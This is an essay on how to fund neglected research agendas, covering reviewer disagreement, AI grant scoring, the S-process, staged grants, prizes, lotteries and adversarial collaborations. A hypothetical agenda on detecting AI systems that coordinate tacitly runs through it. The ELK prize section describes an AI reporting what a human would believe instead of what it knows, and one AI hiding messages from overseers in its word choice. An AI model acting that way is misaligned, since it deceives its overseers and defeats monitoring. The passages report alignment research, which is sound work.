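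*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of ordinary grant review, using 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Only 18% to 29% of the variance in individual scores reflected differences between applications. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to between 50% and 65%. To reach 75%, a common standard for good reliability, the funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application, which is more than the number of people who have written about the physicist's question.

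Subject experts disagreed on scores about 15% more than ordinary panel members did, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Reviewers with more responsibility for assessing an application disagreed about 6% less. These are associations, and experts may have received the hardest cases, but the results suggest that paying a reviewer for a second day could reduce disagreement more than finding a more specialised one.

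Correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers would have reduced the disagreement in Norway by only about 1.5%. In the medical school experiment, however, the reviewer's identity explained 19% of the variation in scores. Sending comparison papers is therefore probably most useful with reviewers who have never worked for the funder.

Reviewers seem better at identifying poor applications than at choosing among good ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that, with a hypothetical cut-off for funding, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the poorer applications but only 33% to 35% of the best. Some of this gap is due to chance, because if most scores fall below the cut-off, even reviewers scoring at random will usually agree that an application fails. The pairs' scores differed more on the poorer applications, but the differences rarely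 changed the decision.

### Whether scores predict results

Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 to see whether better scores led to better research. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, grants scored one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact papers and 14% fewer follow-up patents. The gap in citations was still 15% when they compared applicants with similar publications, earlier grants and institutions, so the reviewers had learned something from the proposals beyond the applicants' reputations.

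In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20%, because the NIH now rarely funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If the NIH had funded only the best-scoring half of these grants, a grant in the top half for citations would have had a 58% chance of selection, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

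Both results can be true if reviewers can tell strong proposals from weak ones but can hardly rank the strong ones. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) finds the same pattern in the wider literature. But the two analyses cover only funded proposals. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* looked at 39,337 applications, of which the NIH funded 17.4%, and explains that a study of funded proposals alone can miss a real link between scores and results. Projects also changed between review and funding, and those with worse scores changed more.

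The findings on disagreement probably apply to speculative fields, because reviewers with no common paradigm are unlikely to agree more than biomedical reviewers, who share textbooks, methods and standards. The findings on prediction are much less useful for these fields. Citations are a rough sign that other researchers found a paper useful when a field has thousands of readers, but on the physicist's agenda they would mostly show whether five other people liked the paper.

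Nobody knows what the rejected work would have achieved, so a funder can't use these studies to estimate how often experts from an adjacent field wrongly reject an unconventional agenda. Even the most distant reviewers in the medical school experiment were medical researchers, and probably closer to the proposals than many game theorists are to AI alignment. The nearest evidence comes from a study of the European Research Council that Schweiger and colleagues describe. It found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk research, mainly at the first stage, when panel members saw only a short description and a CV. If reviewers mark down the physicist's proposal for being strange, they will most likely do it when they are only skimming.

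### AI reviewers

Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six AI models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best, Google's Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, not far below the 0.24 between human reviewers. Its correlation with members of the final panels was lower, at 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panellists. But the panellists had already read the reviewers' scores and comments, which probably made them agree more with each other.

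These figures are weak evidence about the best AI available now. The research councils' secure system could run only small and medium-sized models, which are far weaker than today's leading ones, and the models received only two sections of each application.

Tests of AI scoring measure agreement with human reviewers, so even a model that agreed with them perfectly could share their dislike of novelty. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) tested AI scoring on 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The highest correlation with the experts, 0.33, came from giving Gemma only the titles and summaries. With the full text it was 0.24. One explanation the paper discusses for similar results with journal articles is that models recognise topics and methods that experts tend to favour. A model that works this way would mark down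 a neglected agenda for being unpopular.

The Spanish foundation La Caixa uses AI more cautiously. A model flags the applications that look weakest, two people skim each one, and the foundation rejects it without full review only if both people also judge it weak. This process could still reject a good application if the model and both people are biased against the same unfamiliar style. In the physicist's case, it would be safer to have a model search for game theory papers that already contain her result, then have a game theorist read whatever it finds.

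### Averages and champions

Suppose five reviewers score two proposals out of ten. One receives five 6s, and the other receives 10, 9, 3, 3 and 3. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5.6, but the second wins if the funder backs any proposal with a champion, meaning a reviewer who strongly favours a proposal that others rate as ordinary or poor.

Champions are most useful when a few projects produce most of the value. Suppose the steady proposal is certain to produce benefits worth 1.5 times its cost, while the divisive one would produce benefits worth ten times its cost if its supporters are right and none if they are wrong. The divisive proposal is the better choice if its supporters have more than a 15% chance of being right.

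A proposal can also gain a champion by luck. If scores are purely random, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above. In the medical school experiment, the mean was 5.7 and the standard deviation 2.6, so a proposal's highest score out of five would have averaged about 8.7 even if the scores had been pure noise.

To correct for noise, the funder should move each score back towards the average:

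expected quality = average score + reliability × (proposal's score − average score)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in scores that reflects quality. If it is 30%, the funder should expect a proposal that scores 10 points above average to be only 3 points better than average. The Norwegian figures for a single review were mostly below 30%, and they measure only agreement between reviewers, who can all make the same mistake.

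If one review has a reliability of 30%, the average of five independent reviews has a reliability of 68% (5 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 0.68). The steady proposal's lead of 0.4 points then becomes an expected true lead of 0.27. If scores vary as much as they did at the medical school, the steady proposal has only about a 60% chance of being the better one, so its higher average is a poor reason to choose it.

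The spread of the scores is more informative. With this much noise, five reviewers would differ by chance as widely as 10, 9, 3, 3 and 3 on about one proposal in 35, or about six in a round of 200, so it's worth checking whether there is a better explanation. Perhaps three game theorists gave the 3s because the mathematics was routine, while two alignment researchers gave the high scores because the result would be useful. In that case the reviewers didn't disagree, and separate scores for the mathematics and the usefulness would have shown this. If all five were judging usefulness, the funder should ask the champion to answer the other reviewers' objections in writing.

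The funder should also track how each champion's earlier favourites turned out, and limit how many proposals each reviewer can champion. Otherwise an enthusiastic reviewer can give out 10s without consequence.

### How the S-process works

The S-process limits champions by giving them budgets. Each evaluator specifies which project should get money first, how much it should get before another project becomes a better use of the next dollar, and so on until the money runs out. Funders rank evaluators in the same way, or rank projects directly. If several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets.

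For example, suppose one evaluator controls $3 million and would give the physicist $120,000, while another controls $1 million and would give her $60,000. They split the first $60,000 three to one, paying $45,000 and $15,000, and the larger evaluator pays the remaining $60,000 alone. Eight more evaluators might think the project is worthless, but they pay nothing and can't stop the grant, because Lightcone Commons has no veto. It adds fees of 2% for evaluators and 3% for the platform, or $2,400 and $3,600 on this grant.

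Results from an earlier round suggest that the process helps divisive projects. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommendations from twelve evaluators in three groups. AI Safety Camp, a programme for new researchers, received $200,000 from one group and nothing from the other two. Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, which brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety, received $1,014,000, all but $12,000 from the same group.

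That round also included a simulated evaluator that averaged the preferences of all twelve, and it gave nothing to either organisation. This allows a rare comparison of funding by champions with funding by average preference on the same applications, although nobody yet knows which choices were better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the simulated evaluator controlled only about a tenth of the money and might have funded both organisations if it had controlled more.

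A champion also has to read the application. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (thezvi, 2026) that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's latest round had over 200 applications and that evaluators were expected to spend 30 hours on it, which is under nine minutes per application. Mowshowitz consistently spent more time than expected and thought the process was clearly breaking down. Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore applications outside their expertise, and Mowshowitz plans to do so. This should improve the reviews, but applications on an agenda that no evaluator specialises in may not be reviewed at all.

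Lightcone Commons staff rate every application from one to five stars before evaluators read it. If quick judgments are harshest on strange proposals, an evaluator looking for neglected agendas should read some low-rated applications.

### Conflicts of interest and the missing brake

The departing head of the LTFF argues in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that grantmakers struggle to back low-status ideas partly because full-time grantmaking leaves them little time for technical work or building organisations. The LTFF therefore relied largely on people who mostly did such work and made grants on the side. Even so, it averaged its managers' scores, on a scale from −5 to +5, and at one point required an average above 2.9. If one manager had given the physicist a 5 and two others had each given her a 1, she would not have been funded.

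People who work in a field also know the applicants. Lightcone's confirmed evaluators include Soares and Yudkowsky of MIRI, the LTFF's head Caleb Parikh, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform and was also an LTFF manager. When the LTFF decided to distribute money through Lightcone Commons, the platform waived its fees to avoid the appearance of a conflict. A commenter on *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* approved, but thought the more important conflict was in choosing recipients, many of whom will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

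The 2025 figures don't suggest that evaluators simply paid their own organisations. Soares was in the group that recommended $46,000 for MIRI, while a different group recommended $1,561,000. But the figures don't reveal friendships, and three of the twelve evaluators were anonymous. On an agenda as small as the physicist's, anyone with deep knowledge will probably have a conflict, and excluding them all would leave only reviewers who don't know the work. It is better to let them argue for a proposal, provided they disclose their connections to the applicant and someone else makes the decision.

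The evaluator's fee also creates an incentive to sound convincing to funders. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, whichever projects receive the money and however they turn out. The fee therefore gives evaluators no reason to say that a round has too few good projects, though it also gives them no reason to favour a friend's project.

The lack of a veto matters more when a project could harm people outside it. Suppose each of ten evaluators has an independent 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one. The chance that at least one backs it is 40%, and adding evaluators raises that chance. Funders can read almost all the evaluations before they commit and can refuse to pay, but they can't stop another funder from paying.

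Lightcone Commons has a partial check on people who make grants alone. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 the next round assigns to the project goes back into the budget. Someone whose choices nobody else supports will eventually run out of money, though only after making the grants.

The lack of a veto is mostly an advantage for a year of theoretical work like the physicist's, because a mistake would probably waste $120,000 and her time. A funder can handle riskier projects by asking every evaluator separately whether the work could do harm. One evaluator's low opinion of the quality should not stop a grant that another wants to make, but a specific warning of harm should delay it until someone has answered the warning.

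## Choosing the form and size of the grant

The physicist has asked for a year's salary, but a funder that likes her question could pay for work on it in other ways. It could start with a small grant, support her for five years, or offer a prize for the best detection method. It could also enter her proposal in a lottery, let a single reviewer approve it, or hire a manager to commission the research. The choice affects who applies and what the funder will have learned once the money is spent.

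| Form | Whom it attracts | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Staged grant, in which a small first grant decides whether a larger one follows | People who can accept a short contract | Whether the agenda passes one test |
| Long support for a person | Strong researchers with other offers | How good the person is, and slowly whether the agenda is any good |
| Prize | Newcomers with time to spare | What many people can think of quickly |
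| Partial lottery | Applicants with odd ideas or thin CVs | What a typical fundable proposal achieves |
| Golden ticket, one reviewer's power to approve a proposal alone | Applicants who divide reviewers | Which reviewers choose well, after many rounds |
| Managed programme | Specialists who would take a contract but not write a proposal | Whatever the manager decides to test |

### What a small first grant is worth

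Suppose an agenda has a 10% chance of being worth $100 million, is otherwise worth nothing, and would cost $10 million to pursue. Funding it outright has an expected net value of zero.

Now suppose the funder first spends $0.5 million on a test that 80% of good agendas pass and 10% of bad ones, and pays the $10 million only after a pass. There is an 8% chance that the agenda is good and passes, and a 9% chance that it is bad and passes. In millions of dollars:

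- expected benefit = 8% × 100 = 8
- expected cost of the full programme = 17% × 10 = 1.7
- expected net value = 8 − 1.7 − 0.5 = 5.8

If the test were no better than a coin toss, half of all agendas would pass. The expected benefit and the average cost of the full programme would both be $5 million, so the funder would lose the $0.5 million it spent on the test. With these payoffs, the net value in millions of dollars is 9 × (s − f) − 0.5, where s is the share of good agendas that pass and f the share of bad ones. The test is worth its cost only if good agendas pass at least six percentage points more often than bad ones.

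Staging is a mistake if the agenda is probably good, because the test wrongly stops a fifth of good agendas. With the same test and payoffs, staging is the best choice when the agenda's chance of being good is between about 2% and 31%. The funder should refuse below that range and fund everything at once above it. In the earlier constructed example, the physicist's agenda had a 7.7% chance of being worthwhile before a game theorist approved of it and 25% afterwards, so it would qualify for staging either way.

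A first grant can also be too small to test anything. If a good agenda yields one useful result for every two years of competent work, as assumed earlier, the physicist working alone for a year has a 39% chance of producing one, and four people would have an 86% chance. The larger team would also be more likely to produce something that looks useful on a bad agenda. If each year of work has a 10% chance of doing so, four years would have a 34% chance. Even so, the net value is $4.2 million with four people and $2.5 million with one.

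Staging has two further drawbacks. If waiting for the test reduced the agenda's value by a tenth, the net value in the original example would fall from $5.8 million to $5 million. If the best researchers refused a short contract, and those who accepted could get only 40% of good agendas through the test, the net value would fall to $2.2 million.

### Writing the stopping rule first

The funder and the researcher need to agree on the test for renewing the grant before the first payment. After a year, the researcher will have reasons to think the work is close to succeeding, and the grantmaker who backed it will want to agree. Open Philanthropy, for instance, funded MIRI in stages but set renewal conditions that almost any active organisation could claim to meet.

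The physicist's agreement could fit on a page:

| Term | What they agree |
|---|---|
| Result | Her method examines 100 pairs of AI systems, of which an engineer has trained half to coordinate, and classifies at least 60 correctly |
| Date | Twelve months after the first payment, with at most one extension of three months |
| Judges | The engineer, who keeps the answers secret, and a game theorist who checks the reasoning. Neither gains from a renewal |
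| Informative failure | A written account that would change what the next researcher tries |

A funder who saves money by using fewer pairs will find it harder to tell a good method from guessing. With 100 pairs and a pass mark of 60, a method that only guesses would pass about 3% of the time, while a method that is right 70% of the time would almost always pass. With ten pairs and a pass mark of six, the guessing method would pass 38% of the time and the better method 85%.

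This tests the physicist's method, and a good agenda can start with a bad method. So if she fails, the judges should also say whether other methods would fail for the same reason.

Her failure would be informative if she proved that some kinds of coordination leave no trace, or found a type of pair that always defeats her method and published the code, but not if training the systems took longer than she expected. The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) plans to collect this kind of information from its high-risk grants by asking about obstacles and negative or unexpected findings in project reports, according to its response to the *1000 Ideas Evaluation*. A funder still needs a way to reject empty answers, since anyone can describe a wasted year as a learning experience. One way is to show the report to a researcher who had no part in the grant and ask what they would now do differently.

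The agreement should also say what happens to the researcher if the funding stops. Three months' pay after a refusal to renew would cost $30,000. Without that pay, the physicist might spend the last part of her research year applying for jobs, as Abram Demski did when MIRI closed its Agent Foundations team. A funder may also find it easier to refuse a renewal if the researcher won't lose her income the next week.

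### Supporting a person for years

A researcher who must show a result within twelve months has good reason to choose a question that will yield one. In Wentworth's example, Bob did this, and his funder kept paying him.

The best evidence that longer support avoids this comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on NIH grants. At the time, Howard Hughes appointed people for five years at a time, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. NIH grants had shorter cycles and defined aims, and were hard to renew after a failure. Azoulay and colleagues used the scientists' earlier records to make the groups comparable, then looked at how their output changed after the Howard Hughes appointments.

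"Incentives and Creativity: Evidence from the Academic Life Sciences" estimated that appointment as a Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigator raised a scientist's output of papers by 39%, and of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited paper from before the appointment. Their topics changed too, which suggests that they were exploring and not just doing more of the same work.

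However, Howard Hughes did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have spotted promise that the earlier records did not show. It also paid generously, so money may explain part of the apparent effect of patience. Its candidates had already done excellent work in a field where experts can recognise it, whereas the physicist has a decent writing sample and no record on this question. Five years of her salary would cost $600,000, more than the whole first stage in the example above, and the funder might learn little about the agenda until near the end.

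A funder can combine staging with patience by testing a researcher with small grants before making a large one. The LTFF did something like this with Alexander Turner, who works on why AI systems might seek power and on how training shapes their values. It gave Turner $30,000 in both 2020 and 2021 and $31,500 in 2022, then approved $220,000 for a year's work in 2023. Oliver Habryka, who evaluated the 2023 grant, disagreed strongly with most of Turner's research direction. But Turner had found more of interest in it than Habryka expected, and Habryka thought it especially important to reward work that showed a funder to be partly wrong. We can't tell from one case how often this works, but it is a sensible way to treat a researcher whose agenda the funder doubts.

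The rate of pay also affects who accepts. The LTFF commonly offered new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry. Habryka wanted pay high enough to avoid losing the best people to companies, but low enough not to attract those who mainly wanted money with little supervision. At 70%, the physicist's $120,000 would be right for someone who could earn about $171,000 in industry.

### What a prize found out

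In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, offered prizes for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem Alice gave up in Wentworth's example. The Center illustrated the problem with an AI system that predicts what a camera guarding a diamond will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI might know about the theft, but training on human answers could teach it to report what a person watching the video would believe.

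The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* did not require entrants to solve the problem. The Center had already listed several counterexamples, situations in which every training method it had thought of would fail. A proposal that held up against all of them, so that the Center had to invent a new one, earned $5,000. A promising idea that the Center had not considered could earn $50,000.

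One popular proposal was to reward the AI for giving answers that helped a second AI. The Center objected that the first AI could hide messages in its choice of words. Versions that failed against this simple trick got an honourable mention. Other entrants won prizes for versions that restricted the possible answers or required them to be consistent with one another, which forced the Center to find a harder counterexample.

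The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round of the ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people and paid out $70,000. Its *ELK prize results* gives the final count as 197 proposals, with 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. No prize was larger than $20,000. The number and quality of the entries surprised the organisers, and several contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to them. But most entries explored approaches the organisers had already considered, and different entrants had the same idea more often than the organisers had expected.

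That overlap is useful evidence about an agenda. If dozens of newcomers arrive at the same few ideas and the organisers can break them all, the obvious ideas are probably used up, and the funder should pay for longer work instead of another contest. If the average proposal took 20 hours, the contest bought about two years of work for slightly more than it would cost to fund the physicist for two years, not counting the hours the organisers spent judging.

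Funders learn less from a prize about the people who lose. The organisers warned that losing was not a consistent signal of a proposal's value, and that their standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest. They had also wanted the contest to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing. The LTFF later approved $54,543 for an event where the winners could meet one another and professional alignment researchers. A funder who wants to recruit researchers through a prize should budget for this kind of follow-up.

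The contest worked as well as it did because entrants could check their ideas against a list of counterexamples. The physicist's agenda has no such list and no agreed meaning for "tacit agreement", so a prize offered now would mostly produce more definitions. Once the engineer has built the 100 test pairs, a $20,000 prize for the best detector would be a cheap way to find out whether anyone outside the agenda can do better than the physicist.

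### Lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals and a random draw decides which of the rest get money. The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major funding agency to try one, in 2013, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*. One reason to consider a partial lottery, discussed in the last section, is that reviewers can hardly rank strong proposals. Another, from Gross and Bergstrom (2019), *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, is that competing to write better proposals takes time away from researchers' work.

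In a simplified version of their model, one hundred researchers have projects worth 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1 unit of science, and a funder can pay for ten. Reviewers always recognise the stronger proposal. To win, the ten best researchers have to write proposals so strong that the eleventh, whose project is worth 90, would gain nothing by matching them. Each therefore gives up about 90 units of research, or about 900 in total. The funded projects are worth 955, so science gains only about 55.

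Suppose instead that the best 45 proposals enter a draw for the ten grants. Each has a 22% chance of winning, so the forty-sixth researcher, whose project is worth 55 units, drops out once a proposal takes about 12 units' worth of work. The 45 qualifiers together put in about 550 units' worth. The ten funded projects are worth a total of 780 on average, so science gains a net 230. The average funded project is worse, but the researchers waste much less time.

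In the full model, a lottery among the top 45% of applicants is exactly as efficient as a competition that funds 45% of applicants, no matter how few grants the lottery awards. Researchers who also want the grant for promotion or prestige put even more work into their proposals, and a competition with few winners can then leave science worse off than no competition. Noisy reviewing reduces the waste a little, because even a perfect proposal might not win.

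Gross and Bergstrom chose their numbers for illustration and knew of no real-world comparison between a competition and a lottery. They offer a suggestive case from Australia, where the main medical research funder halved the length of its application form in 2014 and researchers then spent more time on applications. This fits the prediction that effort depends on the value of the grant and the number of winners, not on the length of the form. Alignment funders with short forms may therefore still take up a lot of applicants' time, since few applicants win. The UK AI Security Institute funded fewer than 8% of its applicants, and ACX Grants about 6%.

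Austria's FWF has funded high-risk research through its 1000 Ideas programme since 2019, using anonymous applications and a partial lottery. Its grants of €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years are close to what the physicist wants. In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports on an evaluation of the programme by the consultancy Technopolis. Compared with the FWF's ordinary grants, the lottery weakened the link between winning and an applicant's past citations, and strengthened the link with novel or interdisciplinary publications. Citations to the resulting work also varied more.

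Vingre takes the wider spread as a sign that the programme is working as intended, but worse failures would also widen the spread. It is a good sign only if the best projects did better than the best conventional ones. Technopolis' *Evaluation of the Austrian Science Fund (FWF) 1000 Ideas programme* (2026) states that the FWF commissioned it. The FWF's ordinary grants are also usually much larger and longer than 1000 Ideas grants, so the lottery is not the only difference between the two groups.

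Applicants' answers about failure are also hard to interpret. A large majority thought their projects might well not succeed as planned, but only about a quarter of the winners later said theirs had missed its original aims. The projects may have been less risky than they sounded, or the aims may have been loose enough for most results to meet them. Most winners had no trouble publishing, even when their hypothesis was wrong, which should reassure a young researcher considering an odd agenda.

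Funders can instead hold the lottery before peer review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* examines a German funding line that did this, and reports a lower estimated cost and greater representation of women. This approach saves time for applicants who lose the draw, but a strong proposal is no more likely to be read than a weak one.

A lottery suits a call that covers many agendas, but it is of little use for a single agenda with six authors and one applicant. Because only luck separates the winners from the qualified applicants who lost, the funder can check on both groups two years later and compare them fairly.

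### Golden tickets

The Villum Foundation in Denmark gives individual reviewers more power in the Villum Experiment, its scheme for unorthodox research. The scheme began in 2017 and makes grants of one to two million kroner (roughly $150,000 to $300,000) for up to two years. Three members of a 21-person panel rate each anonymous application without consulting one another (Villum Foundation, *Villum Experiment selection process*). Each reviewer can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. It looks at CVs only in a final screening, which can disqualify applicants.

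Each reviewer has only one golden ticket to give, so a ticket is a better signal than a score of 10. The physicist would still find it hard to get one, because only three people would read her proposal and one of them would have to prefer it to every other proposal in the pile. Tickets help proposals that someone loves, but one that all three readers find fairly promising has to compete on its scores.

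Research on the scheme has not yet tested whether the decisive votes went to better projects. *Fun and less fun funding* (Kjær and Høg, 2023) is based on interviews with grantees, who found the conditions less intrusive than those of ordinary grants and said this affected how they did their research. *Gender Disparity in Funding Rates in Double-Blind Grant Peer Review* (Madsen, Mongeon and Schneider, 2025) examines success rates for men and women.

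The scheme is popular with researchers. In *Villum Experiment 2025*, the Villum Foundation reports that so many apply that low success rates waste researchers' time and overloaded reviewers may choose badly. The foundation tried a two-stage call in response. An alignment funder that advertised golden tickets for strange ideas should expect the same problem.

### Hiring someone to commission the work

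With all of these forms, the funder waits for someone to propose the right project. A manager with a budget can instead decide what work is missing and hire people to do it. DARPA, the US defence research agency, runs its programmes this way. Google did something similar when it paid several groups to re-test cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear fusion can happen near room temperature.

This would suit the physicist's agenda better than most, because her agenda needs an agreed definition of tacit agreement and a set of test cases before it needs more detection methods. An economist could write the definition in a few months and an engineer could build the test cases, but neither is likely to apply for a grant in a field they have never heard of. A manager could call them, then pay two or three teams, including the physicist's, to try their methods on the same test cases.

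The evidence for managed programmes is weaker than the argument for them. DARPA's admirers point to successes such as the forerunner of the internet, but don't show how many programmes failed. Gross and Bergstrom suggest that having programme officers scout for projects would reduce the effort wasted on writing proposals, but warn that the money may go to people who are already successful and that newcomers may find it harder to get funded. A programme also depends on one manager's judgment. If the manager misunderstands the question, every team will work on the wrong version of it, so someone else should apply the stopping rule.

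Good managers are scarce, too. A manager paid $200,000 a year might be worth hiring for a $2 million programme, but not to supervise one grant of $120,000.

### Should funders accept many duds?

Some funders would think this much care about stopping is misplaced. A co-founder of Manifold, a prediction-market site, has asked whether funding work on the long-term future is more like admitting a class to Harvard or investing in very young companies. Harvard has to avoid bad choices because each student's quality affects the other students and the university's reputation. An early investor can accept 99 failures to avoid missing one Facebook. The co-founder prefers the second comparison and adds that the best projects often don't look good at the start. Manifold looked sketchy when it applied for an ACX grant, and other funders had turned it down.

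Suppose each $120,000 grant has a 1% chance of producing something worth $20 million. The average grant is worth $200,000, well above its cost, even though 99% of them fail. But a funder who makes 100 such grants has a 37% chance of seeing no success at all. The first 50 would all fail 61% of the time, so the funder could learn little from 50 straight failures about whether the strategy was sound or the projects were badly chosen.

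Grantmakers often don't find out which of their grants succeeded, whereas investors eventually learn from the share price which companies did. For example, the LTFF gave Manifold's founders $200,000 in February 2022. More than a year later, the manager who had investigated the grant was still broadly glad of it, but had become more confused about its total value. If funders can't recognise their successes, they can't know whether those successes make up for the grants that failed.

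The main reply to the many-duds argument is that a grant, unlike an investment, can do harm that exceeds the money put in. It could fund a campaign so combative that it turns officials against AI safety, or a researcher who publishes something dangerous. If each grant in the example also had a 1% chance of doing $10 million of harm, its expected net value would fall from $80,000 to minus $20,000. The Manifold co-founder accepts that such harm is possible but thinks the best projects are much better than the worst ones are bad. That is more plausible for mathematics than for political campaigns. Staging doesn't protect against harm that a small grant can do in its first month, such as publishing a dangerous idea. A funder has to check for that risk before paying anything.

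For research that is unlikely to do harm, the many-duds argument mostly supports funding many first stages. In the staging example, $100 million would fund ten agendas in full from the start, with a 65% chance that at least one is good and an expected net value of zero. A first stage costs $0.5 million, and the full programmes that follow add an average of $1.7 million per agenda tested, so the same money could test about 45 agendas. The chance of funding at least one good agenda in full rises to 98%, and the expected net value rises to about $260 million. The funder ends up with many more duds, but most cost $0.5 million each instead of $10 million.

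### What later checking found

The LTFF took this kind of risk early on. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) checked the results of grants from November 2018 and April 2019, when the fund had begun making more speculative grants. The recipients had had at least two years to produce something.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
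| As expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%), with about 41% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere, who describes the success rate as 30% to 40%, at first found it disappointing but then thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate would be 48% if the six grants with little information all failed, and 74% if they all succeeded.

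Sempere relied on brief searches of Google and two online forums, made the judgments mostly alone, and left out five more grants because of a possible conflict of interest. The ratings also compare each grant with what people expected of it, so a modest project can count as a success. Even the clear successes were in output, such as a $39,000 grant for videos about AI alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant better than expected but did not know whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or donor. The evaluation therefore can't settle the many-duds argument, which depends on how much the few best grants achieved.

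Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seem to have performed significantly better. That supports small first grants, which let people without a record build one. It also shows the danger of waiting for applicants to prove themselves through unpaid work, because the funder would then get only those who could afford to do it.

When Sempere followed up on grantees who had left no trace online, some turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find. The LTFF had paid for that work, but other researchers could not build on it, and a later funder could easily have assumed the grants had failed. Sempere kept most judgments of individual grantees private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk. A funder can avoid both problems by withholding the last $5,000 of each grant until the researcher posts a page on what they tried and what happened,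 with no judgment of the person.

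## Building checks into the research

If the physicist gets her grant, the stopping rule will show after a year whether her method can identify coordinating AI systems. By then she may have spent eight months building on a proof with a mistake near the beginning, or measured something that nobody else would call coordination. A funder can pay for checks that catch such errors earlier, but each check catches only some of them.

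| Error | Check that can find it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A theory stretches to fit any result | Opponents agree on predictions in advance | Mistakes that both sides share |
| An effect appears only when believers look for it | Capable outsiders repeat the work | Effects under conditions the outsiders can't reach |
| A claim is too vague to be wrong | A measurement that strangers can repeat | Whether the measurement captures the claim |
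| A proof has an invalid step | A computer checks the proof | Whether the theorem describes real AI systems |
| A correct result is old or useless | Specialists review it for pay | Whatever the specialists don't know |

### Opponents who agree on a test

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a study together and agree in advance which results would count against each side. The largest programme of this kind is in consciousness research, which has far more theories than researchers can test. A survey cited in the *New York Times* (Zimmer, 2025) counted 29 theories.

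Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Our Structured Adversarial Collaboration Projects* describes a $30 million commitment to consciousness research, centred on up to five large adversarial collaborations. The foundation first brings rival theorists together at a workshop to look for an experiment that could distinguish between their theories. Of the six workshops it held from 2018 to 2021, five led to a grant, ten months to two and a half years later. At the other, the theorists could not find a suitable experiment. That workshop was still useful, because a workshop costs far less than a study that can't tell two theories apart.

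The first grant funded a test of two well-known theories. Stanislas Dehaene's global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central role. Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with a network's power to influence itself as a whole. Its supporters expect to find that power mainly towards the back of the brain.

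*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the two theories on 256 people. The team showed them faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. It tracked blood flow in the brains of 120 participants and magnetic fields in 102, and recorded from electrodes inside the brains of 34 patients with epilepsy. Supporters of both theories had agreed on three predictions, with rules for passing and failing, and Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the protocol four months before the team presented its final results.

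| Prediction about | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
| Where brain activity reveals what a person sees | Passed. The back of the brain revealed both the type of image and which way a face pointed | Mixed. The front revealed the type of image, but mostly not which way a face pointed |
| How activity changes while an image stays on screen | Passed, although information about a face's direction faded early | Failed. The front responded when an image appeared, but not when it vanished |
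| Which areas synchronise | Failed. Synchrony at the back was brief, not sustained | Failed on the agreed measure, but passed on one the team added later |

Some of the failed predictions are hard to blame on the equipment. None of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted response to both the start and the end of an image, but electrodes in visual areas did, so the method could detect the pattern where it existed.

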